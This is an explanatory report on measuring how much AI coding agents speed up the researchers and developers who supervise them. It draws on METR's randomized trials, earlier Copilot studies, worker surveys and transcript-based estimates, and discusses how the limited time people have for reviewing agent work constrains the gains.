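# How much AI agents speed up the researchers who supervise them, and how many agents one person can direct

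## What it means for an agent to make a researcher more productive

An AI agent is a system built around a large language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a terminal (where programmers type commands), without a human instruction at each step. Software engineers and AI researchers now give agents work that lasts for hours. A person still has to supervise the agent, which means choosing and describing the task, correcting the agent along the way and checking the result. Published estimates of how much more a person achieves with agents differ widely, partly because "productivity" can refer to several quantities.

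Large plans depend on how much agents can speed up the researchers who supervise them. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, working under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It said it already had a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Expanding research this way, including safety research, assumes that people can direct the agents and check their work.

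*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) compares how much checking a research process needs with how much people can do. Agents could free up researchers' time for checking. They could also produce more code, experiments and decisions to check, while researchers lose the hands-on knowledge that helps them notice errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on their staff's productivity and use of agents, but none on whether staff understand the work. Researchers' limited time for checking also limits fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy.

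### Three generations of tools

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) sort AI coding tools into three generations in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. The first is autocomplete, which came into wide use after GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022. Copilot suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Interactive agents followed in early 2025. Given a written request, an interactive agent searches the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again, while the programmer watches and approves the changes. Agents of the third generation work alone on a task the programmer assigns, and GitHub released one in May 2025. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either interactively or alone, so the difference between the last two generations often lies in the size of the task and how closely the programmer watches. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes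 agents that delegate hours of work to other agents.

A result about one generation of AI coding tools does not carry over to another, because the human does a different job in each. With autocomplete, the person still writes the program and reads each suggestion, so the tool saves typing and recall. An interactive agent writes the program while the person watches. When an agent runs alone, the person mostly describes the task at the start and judges the result at the end. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a slowdown of about 20% from its earlier trial of experienced open-source developers, but the data are from February to June 2025, when agents that run alone had only just become available.

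### One task, from briefing to accepted result

In an invented example, a researcher suspects that duplicate documents in the training data make a small language model worse at arithmetic. She decides that the question is worth some computing time (choosing). Then she writes a brief setting out the data, the model size, what to hold fixed and which test counts (specifying). While she waits, the agent writes a script to remove the duplicates, trains two models, restarts a run that crashes and returns a chart with a summary. She reads the code and discovers that the agent removed duplicates from the test as well, so the two scores are not comparable (reviewing). She sends it back with a correction or fixes the script herself (repairing). In a software project, the standard way for the agent to hand over its work is a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase. A person then asks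 for revisions or merges it into the project's main version.

How the time divides depends on how much the brief leaves open. Anthropic describes its employees taking on more open-ended tasks as they gain experience, from repairing a broken export button, to finding out why a network slows down under load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. The results of narrow tasks like the first take little judgement to check. On more open-ended tasks, the agent makes more of the choices, and the reviewer has to work out what they were before she can judge them.

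Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes choosing a task, twenty specifying it, forty reviewing the agent's work and twenty repairing it, and the agent runs for three hours. She has worked for an hour and a half. If the whole job would have taken her six hours by hand, the speedup is 6/1.5 = 4, provided she does other useful work during the run. If she sits and watches instead, the task takes her four and a half hours and the speedup drops to about 1.3.

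Failure matters as much, because if the result is worthless and she has to start again by hand, she spends seven and a half hours on a six-hour job. If she can accept the result with probability *p* and can salvage nothing from a failure, her expected time is 1.5 + 6(1 − *p*) hours. Delegating breaks even at *p* = 0.25. At *p* = 0.7 the expected time is 3.3 hours, a speedup of 1.8, which is less than half the speedup of 4 that she gets when the agent succeeds.

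### Five quantities under one name

People use "productivity" to mean several things, including time per task. Each of the five meanings below compares work with AI to work without it.

| Quantity | What it counts | The comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Human working time from start to accepted result. Speedup is the time without AI divided by the time with AI; below 1 it is a slowdown | The same person doing the same task, to the same standard, without AI |
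| Output | Lines of code, pull requests, papers | The same person's count over an equal period without AI |
| Value of the work | What the work is worth to the person, the team or its leaders | The work that the same person would have chosen to do without AI, and its worth |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which a researcher's total useful output rises, over all parts of the job | The same person's whole job without AI, thinking and meetings included |
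| Pace of progress | How fast a laboratory's models improve | The same laboratory with the same computing power and no help from AI |

These can differ within a single working day. A METR (2026) note on how people change their tasks once they have AI gives the example of an engineer who spends eight hours on four documents and four pull requests, one hour on each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up the documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

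Output has doubled if measured by the number of pull requests. The work done in the new eight-hour day would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 12/8 = 1.5. The work done in the old day would now take six hours, a speedup of 8/6 = 1.33. The gain in value lies between those two speedups, depending on how well an extra pull request makes up for a missing document. For example, if value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, a factor of 1.41.

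The gap between the figures widens as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a pull request takes one hour instead of five, the same calculation gives 1.67 on the old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on the new tasks, while the number of pull requests rises fivefold. METR's ordering, with value in the middle, assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and know where AI helps them. If they misjudge where AI helps, the order can reverse.

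METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick to do. METR (2026), which introduces a survey of technical workers, gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which is slow to build by hand, quick to build with AI, and not very important to the project. Building the dashboard counts as a large speedup and produces many lines of code, but it adds little value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that lines of code are also a weak measure because AI may use more of them for the same function.

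The most careful definition of researcher uplift is a thought experiment in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 essay about one of Anthropic's models by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A laboratory gives up AI, and in exchange everyone there works *X* times faster, in meetings and in thought as well as at the keyboard. The uplift is the value of *X* at which the laboratory would have no preference between the two. Redwood Research warns against measuring uplift by the equivalent number of extra employees or by the share of work AI does. Having *X* times as many employees is worth much less than having the same employees work *X* times faster, and having AI do 90% of the work by some count, such as lines written, is worth far less than a tenfold acceleration.

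A laboratory's overall pace of progress depends on computing power for experiments and training runs as well as on what its researchers do. Doubling every researcher's useful output without adding computing power would therefore not make its models improve twice as fast.

### Why a fast part makes a smaller difference to the whole

Much of the distance between a speedup on coding and an uplift over the whole job is plain arithmetic. The rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967 about computers. If a share *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

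1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding takes four hours of an eight-hour day and an agent makes it three times faster, coding drops to an hour and twenty minutes, the other work still takes four hours, and the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5. Making coding ten times faster gives an overall speedup of 1.8, and even instant coding gives only 2, because the other four hours remain. Speeding up a larger share of the job helps more than using a faster agent. If 80% of the job went three times faster, the overall speedup would be 2.1, more than instant coding gives when coding is half the job. The one-half share is an assumption that Kwa uses because it is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it.

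Supervision reduces the speedup further because it adds work that the old job did not contain. In that eight-hour day, an extra hour of reviewing lowers the speedup from 1.5 to 1.26. The law also applies within a single delegated task. If the agent in the experiment on duplicate documents had finished instantly, the researcher would have waited less but still spent an hour and a half of her own time, so the speedup would still have been 4. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to an organisation, where human review limits the pace if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it.

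But Amdahl's law assumes that people keep the same mix of work, and they don't. For METR's engineer, it gives a speedup of 1.33 on her old tasks, but the value of her work rose by a factor of 1.41 because she spent the time she saved on the work that had become faster. Kwa makes the general point with a model of research output. In this model, the gain can't exceed 2 if code is useless without a matching amount of other work, but it can if code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher runs ten quick experiments instead of deliberating over which one to run.

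### The comparison that nobody can observe directly

Measuring any of the five quantities requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, because nobody can watch the same person do the same task for the first time twice. Each way of making that comparison measures something slightly different. A laboratory can compare this year's output with its output before agents existed, but its staff, projects and code have changed as well. A survey can ask people how long their work would have taken without AI, but they have to imagine work they never did. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) had the same participants work with Copilot and with an agent. It had no condition without AI, so it measures only the effect of moving from one AI tool to another. Tests that compare an agent working alone with human experts leave out the human supervisor. The Decoder's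 *METR introduces a new metric* says the result of one such test reveals very little about how much AI speeds up human researchers.

A randomized trial comes closest to measuring how much AI speeds up a researcher. Participants list the tasks they plan to do, and each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so the two groups of tasks should differ only in that respect. METR (2026) calls comparing researchers with and without AI the ideal way to measure AI's contribution to research, but very difficult to do accurately. It began such a trial with software developers in August 2025. Some declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, or did not finish tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, which METR thinks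 probably lowered its estimate of the speedup.

Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long either task had taken them. Trials of this kind become more expensive as agents improve, because working without AI takes more and more extra effort, and fewer people will agree to do it at a given rate of pay.

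## Time taken on a task: randomized trials with experienced developers

METR ran its first trial of this kind from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, a speedup factor of about 0.84 (1/1.19). This is still the cleanest comparison of task time with and without AI for experienced developers, because METR's later attempt to repeat the measurement ran into serious trouble. However, developers have since replaced the AI tools used in the trial.

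### The early-2025 trial

All 16 developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and their maintainers hold new code to a high standard. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split longer ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer then estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise, the developer could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language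 model.

Listing the tasks before random assignment avoids the weaknesses of counting lines of code or pull requests, because the task stays the same and only the time should vary.

Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can search the project, edit files and run commands. They mostly ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, and they used Cursor's agent on 55% of the AI-allowed tasks. The developers typically recorded their screens. They submitted each result as a pull request and made the changes reviewers asked for. They reported their active working time before and after review, so the total ran from reading the task to having code ready to merge. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each.

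### How METR arrived at 19%

On a plain comparison of averages, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer. But the coin had dealt slightly harder tasks to that group. Before the flip, the developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for the tasks that ended up there, against 106 minutes for the rest. Becker and colleagues corrected for difficulty with a regression:

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

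Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the task was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if it wasn't, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Taking logarithms turns the effect into a percentage, so the same percentage change counts equally for a twenty-minute fix and a four-hour feature. The *F* term controls for difficulty, and it can't bias the result because the developers wrote their forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

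The percentage change in time is then *e*^β − 1. METR's estimate of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it. The 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, or a speedup factor of 0.98 to 0.72. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slowdown too small to notice to a severe one, but are hard to reconcile with the large speedups that other studies had found.

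### Where the time went

The screen recordings give some idea of how AI affected the time developers took. METR had people label 143 hours of video, at a resolution of about ten seconds, and used the 84 hours that passed its checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. The share of time with nothing happening on the screen also rose somewhat. Waiting took about 4% of the time on AI-allowed tasks, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9%. Together, that is roughly 15 minutes of a two-hour task.

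The developers spent much of that effort on code they then threw away. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and 75% said they read every line. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then reverted all of its changes and wrote the solution by hand.

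Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the low reliability of the AI's output and how well the developers knew their projects. AI slowed developers down more on tasks where they rated themselves highly experienced and on tasks they could do without looking much up. A developer who maintained a specialised part of one codebase said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me" on it.

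The size and age of the projects also seem to have contributed to the slowdown, since developers described the agent editing unrelated parts of a file or introducing as many errors as it fixed. Much of what a maintainer knows is unwritten and hard to put into a prompt, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay to handle old data. The remaining cause is over-optimism. AI use was optional, so developers could have stopped if they had noticed it was slowing them down, but they believed throughout that it was speeding them up.

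The evidence was mixed or missing for ten of the other possible causes, and there was evidence against six. One of these possible causes is that some developers may have accepted slower work because it felt easier. Several said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The trial was too small to measure differences between subgroups with any precision, and the paper presents the whole analysis as suggestive.

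### Objections to the result

The sample was small, with only sixteen developers, but Becker and colleagues argue that the average doesn't depend on one or two of them, because three-quarters slowed down individually. Other ways of estimating the effect also gave similar answers. The interval became somewhat wider when they resampled the developers as well as the tasks, to account for the chance that a different set of developers might have taken part. Because the original interval started at +2%, it couldn't widen much without including zero. The evidence against a large average speedup in this group is much stronger than the evidence for a 19% slowdown.

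A second complaint was that the developers had too little practice with Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, and METR trained them with a half-hour call and occasional tips afterwards. But the developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the newcomers, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference to the result.

The skill might still take much longer to learn. The only developer who had reported more than 50 hours on Cursor sped up by about 25%. After the paper went online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial began. This developer had slowed down. Counting both brings the estimated effect for the experienced group to about zero, but two developers are too few to settle the question.

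METR agrees with the objection that the projects were unusual. It names the developers' familiarity with the code and the code's size and maturity as likely reasons for the slowdown, and says the result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in code the developer doesn't know. The tasks were also shorter than much of the developers' normal work, because METR had asked for pieces of two hours or less.

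The developers timed themselves, which could have introduced errors, but on the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by video length and 24% by reported time. Reviewers had not reached about 12% of the pull requests by the end of the trial, so METR had to estimate how long changes after review would have taken. Even assuming a full hour for one group and no time for the other, the slowdown was still between 14% and 23%.

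The developers may have done more within each task when they had AI, which is harder to rule out. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work on the AI-allowed tasks, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in so small a trial (*p* = 0.16), and more code does not necessarily mean more functionality. The developers who reported that their tasks grew slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if task growth had caused the slowdown.

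### Earlier trials that found large gains

The first trials of Copilot had very different results. In 2023 Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished in 55.8% less time, or about 2.3 times as fast. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that the trial had 95 participants and that GitHub, which makes Copilot, measured the result with its own researchers. Cui and colleagues later ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the average gain in those experiments was 26%, and that junior developers got most of it while senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no speedup.

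These results are all compatible. Peng and colleagues measured time, as METR did, but their developers wrote a small program from scratch, with automatic tests to show when it was finished. Much public code does the same job, so the model's training data probably included many versions of it. The developers did not have to fit a change into a million lines of existing code or satisfy a maintainer. Paradis and colleagues (2024), whose trial also used a set task, found a smaller gain of 21%.

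Cui and colleagues studied people doing their real jobs, but they measured output by counting pull requests. That count can rise much more than the speed at which people do their old tasks, as it did for METR's engineer. Developers can also split one change into several pull requests. Experience also matters. If the senior developers in Cui and colleagues' trial gained almost nothing from autocomplete, it isn't very surprising that METR's developers, with five years on the same project, lost time with a more demanding tool.

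The same pattern appears within METR's trial. AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast that it would save at least a third of their time. The slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought a task that used them would have taken three more hours without AI.

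Becker and colleagues point out that none of the earlier studies they list combined real tasks, developers who knew the code well, a measure fixed in advance and a model better than GPT-4. METR's trial had all four, but its sample was about three hundred times smaller than that of Cui and colleagues. Ranking the studies' percentages makes little sense in any case. According to *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, researchers have recorded task time in seconds, hours, percentages and survey ratings, on whole tasks and on parts of tasks, so one can usually compare only whether time went up or down.

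### Moving from a copilot to an agent

Almost all of this evidence concerns autocomplete and chat. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) classes every earlier study of AI and productivity as a test of these first-generation tools. That is slightly too strong, because the developers in METR's trial often used Cursor's agent, although they supervised it closely.

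In April and May 2025, Chen and colleagues compared Copilot with a coding agent in a study of 20 students. The study had no condition without AI. All the students used Copilot every week, and none had used a coding agent. Each had 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands, an open-source agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in random order. Each student did the same type of task both times, either analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing project or fixing a bug in one. The researchers picked problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

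With Copilot, 25% of the solutions were correct, and with the agent, 60% were. Among the correct solutions, participants spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. This twofold speedup counts only the time between the agent's turns, when participants read its output and wrote the next message. With the agent's running time included, the average is 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with Copilot.

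The right total depends on what the person does during the other 15 minutes. The participants had nothing else to do, and one reported "just kind of sitting there". Someone with a second task to work on would have saved half the time. The comparison is also rough. It leaves out everyone who failed, and with 20 participants it rests on roughly five solutions with Copilot and twelve with the agent. Some of those twelve solved data-analysis problems that nobody solved with Copilot, so the two averages cover different problems.

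Finishing a first task quickly can also leave people less prepared for the next one. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer-science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Both groups then extended their programs with only the chatbot to help. The agent group was no quicker at this, and not much more accurate, although it had started from better code.

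The agent in that study ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and in ordinary work people would also have the agent for the second task. Still, a trial that stops timing when the code is ready to merge measures the time saved on the first task but not any time a person later loses because they don't understand the merged code.

### METR's second trial

METR began its second trial in August 2025, when open-source developers were taking up Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories from 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. The procedure was the same as in the first trial.

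| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The +19% figure covers all 16 developers, while the −18% figure covers only the ten who agreed to come back, so the change is not measured on the same group. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, partly because of what participants said in conversation. It calls its data unreliable and regards them as very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

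The problem was that developers were reluctant to work without AI. After the first trial, one developer had already said they would be unlikely to join another for this reason, and by late 2025 it had become a common reason to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it less worthwhile to work slowly without AI. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, and that the lower pay contributed, but the two changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

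Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two, because he might be randomly assigned to do them without it. One developer completed none of his no-AI tasks. If people give up on the no-AI tasks that turn out to be long, the average time for the remaining ones is shorter, and AI appears less useful than it was.

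Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. A saving in time could therefore come with worse code or better code, and the time measurements would not show which.

### How much the missing work could hide

This kind of selection effect can make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has tasks that would take 100 hours without AI. She submits 70 hours' worth to the trial and withholds the 30 hours' worth on which AI would help most. AI saves 4% on the submitted work, which then takes 67.2 hours, and would save 60% on the withheld work, which would then take 12 hours. All the work would take 79.2 hours with AI, a saving of about 21% and a speedup of 1.26. The trial measures only the submitted tasks, so its result is a saving of 4% and a speedup of 1.04.

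The randomization worked, and the 4% is correct for the tasks the developer was willing to submit. Recruiting ten times as many people like her would only make that estimate more precise.

The same arithmetic limits how much speedup the study could miss because developers withheld tasks. If AI did the withheld 30 hours of work instantly, the developer would still need 67.2 hours for the rest, so she would be about 1.5 times as fast overall. To double her overall speed, she would have to withhold almost half of her work, and AI would have to do all of it instantly. METR's range of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, so the share of work withheld may well be smaller than in the example. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, which would limit the bias.

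That limit does not apply to the developers who did not take part. They may include the heaviest users of agents, whose speedup could be several times that of the participants. The trial has no data on them, so its result is weak evidence about the people whose productivity matters most for forecasts of AI research.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to roughly estimate the bias. TFD found that AI cut task time by 6% over the whole sample, and by about 25% for the developer who gained most. It cut time by 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. This raised the estimated overall saving to about 20%.

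TFD deliberately uses values that lean towards a high speedup and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess. The calculation also has to assume that the missing tasks resemble the best cases in the data, although developers said they withheld tasks because those were more extreme. It shows that moderate assumptions about selection can raise the estimated saving from 6% to 20%, but it can't rule out a higher true figure.

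### When the developer works on something else

The other problem was how to time a task while an agent runs alone.

A task might take two hours by hand. With an agent, the developer might spend 15 minutes writing the brief and 25 minutes checking the result, with the agent running for 90 minutes in between. The task then takes 130 minutes from start to finish, 8% longer than by hand, but only 40 minutes of the developer's active time, a saving of two-thirds. METR asked for active time in its first trial, and the two measures stayed fairly close while people worked on one thing at a time.

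Active time is hard to count when the developer spends those 90 minutes on a second task and occasionally checks on the agent. The minutes spent checking belong to the first task, but each interruption also slows down the second, because the developer has to refocus, and nobody can time that reliably. If the second task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, the interruptions make work without AI look slower than it is, and so make AI look better. A developer who logs both tasks from start to finish makes AI look worse instead, because the log shows 220 minutes of work in a 130-minute period.

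METR judged this less serious than the selection effects, since it affected only the developers who ran agents in the background. But more accurate records would not fully solve the problem, because when someone has several agents at work, the time each task takes depends on what else is going on. A better measure would be how much work the person finishes in a day, but that has the difficulties of counting output that METR had designed its trials to avoid.

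### Trials that do not ask people to give up AI

METR listed six ways to continue, each with a drawback. One is to run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay. Fewer people should then drop out or break the rules, but the trials would cost more. Another is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. People would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

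METR could also give every developer the same task, as Peng and colleagues did, but this would lose the realism of work that developers choose themselves. The other three options would replace the experiment on human working time with observations of how developers use AI in practice, better questionnaires, or tests of how well agents complete tasks alone.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, November 2026) reports a pilot of the fixed-task design that compared one AI model with another instead of comparing AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, run as fast as possible. They were randomly assigned the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance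 that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

This design removes the main reasons for refusing, because everyone gets a capable agent and participants can't withhold a task the researchers chose. Only active human time is limited, so the agent can run in the background without using up the participant's hours. But the result comes from a single task, and one that favours agents, since a script's running time gives a clear number to improve. Progress on such tasks also tends to slow once the easy gains are gone, so a modest improvement in the final script can correspond to a large saving in hours. The 1.8 therefore may not carry over to work with a fixed end.

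The pilot measures a gain on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already provided, so its 1.8 can't be compared directly with the 1.04 or 1.22 from the second trial. The figures can't be multiplied together either, because the tasks and the people differ. METR could track how the speedup changes by comparing each new model with the one before, and nobody would have to work without AI. Measuring the total speedup would still require some participants to do the same task without AI.

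## Reported and estimated speedup: surveys and transcripts

Asking people how much faster they work with AI costs far less than running a trial, and nobody has to give up AI to answer. But METR's early-2025 trial gave a strong reason to distrust the answers. The developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. After the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. Their estimate implies a speedup factor of 1.25, about 1.5 times the 0.84 that METR measured.

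### Why the developers misjudged their speed

Experts made the same mistake as the developers. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39% and machine-learning experts by 38%, according to the trial's abstract as it appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The experts had not done any of the tasks, so their error came from general expectations about AI, which the developers may have shared. It is harder to explain why the developers' estimates barely changed after they had done the work.

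A slowdown of this size is difficult for developers to notice. On a two-hour task, 19% is about 23 minutes. Each developer did eight or nine tasks with AI on average and never repeated one without it, so a task that ran twenty minutes over could have been harder than it looked. Working with AI also took less effort, which may have misled them because time can seem to pass faster when work is easy. Or they may have remembered one large time saving better than several small losses. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) reports that the developers estimated the savings after each task, which, if correct, makes fading memory a less likely cause. The trial can't separate these explanations.

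More practice would not necessarily close the gap between estimated and real speedup. Practised users learn which tasks suit an agent and when to give up on it, which should raise their real speedup. But to judge that speedup accurately, they also need to have done similar work by hand recently, and the heaviest users have done the least. METR knows of no other study that collected both estimates and measured times from the same people, so there is no direct evidence on users with a year or two of practice. They probably still misjudge their speedup, but the size of the error could be quite different now. Even if they overestimate as much as before, they may be much faster than without AI, because the tools have improved.

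### METR's survey of technical workers

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who responded between February and April. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years and using agents for seven months.

METR asked respondents one question about speed and three about value. For the speed question, respondents estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For the first value question, they estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. For the second, they estimated how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. For the third, they gave a fraction of the value of their work instead of a multiple.

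The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to be higher than value because of Cadillac tasks, which people would have skipped without AI. In its example, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, her week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so her speedup is 3.9 times even if the website adds almost nothing to her research. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger.

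The answers about value were less consistent than they should have been. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say that they would have produced about half the value without it, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR had also expected people to name a larger number of copies of themselves than of months, because splitting one person's job among several people wastes time, but it did not clearly find this. The respondents seem to have had a general sense that AI helps a lot, and to have given different numbers depending on how the question was worded.

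For one of the value questions, METR also asked about the past and the future. The median respondent estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The change in wording raises the median from 1.4 to 2, which is almost as large as the gain respondents reported between March 2025 and March 2026.

The March 2025 figure of 1.3 is the only one in the series that we can compare with a measurement. METR notes that it roughly matches what the developers in its trial believed at the time, since they forecast a 24% time saving, which is a speedup of 1.32. But those developers had actually slowed down, so the match shows only that the two groups held similar beliefs. The survey's respondents were different people with different projects, and 1.3 may have been right for them.

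METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR offers four explanations and leans weakly towards the first, that its staff knew about the trial and lowered their estimates, bringing them closer to the truth. They may instead have lowered them too far, their work may suit AI less well, or they may have less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. If the first explanation is right, everyone else's estimates are too high. Nobody can check this from the survey, because METR did not measure anyone's work.

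METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of two people's work, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two more because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents can do. Another person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity, not in value. The remaining two had given too little detail to judge.

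The sample was also far from representative. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, its own contacts and the social network X, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. It paid around 70% of participants, $200 on average. People who used AI more, or who used Claude Code or Codex, reported larger gains. They may have become better at using AI, or they may have taken it up because it suited their work. Enthusiasts may also report higher numbers for the same experience.

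Surveys have generally produced higher estimates than experiments. Part of the difference may be due to timing. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments other than its own date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were better. It would therefore be a mistake to correct the survey's 3x speedup to 2x by dividing it by the 1.5x overestimate from the 2025 trial.

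### Estimating the time saved from transcripts

Agents leave a record of their work, which makes it possible to estimate a speedup without asking people for one. METR tried this in February 2026 with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff, all from January. For each person and each day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / human time with AI

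To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, METR first had GPT-4o shorten the transcripts by summarising what the agent did while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then identified the requests that had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results. METR told it to count no time for work the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

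METR measured the human time by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was active in several sessions. Someone who typed messages in 18 windows would count as having worked three hours. If the judge estimated that the results would have taken 12 hours unaided, the factor for that day would be 4.

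This count of human time is rough. It leaves out time spent reading without typing a message, such as half an hour reading code, which makes the factor too high. It also counts a full ten minutes for a single short message, which makes the factor too low. Reading an agent's work is a large part of supervising it, so the missing reading time could matter a lot.

METR checked the judge's estimates of unaided time against 34 estimates by its staff, most of them about their own sessions. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and most were longer. The judge ranked tasks by length fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale.

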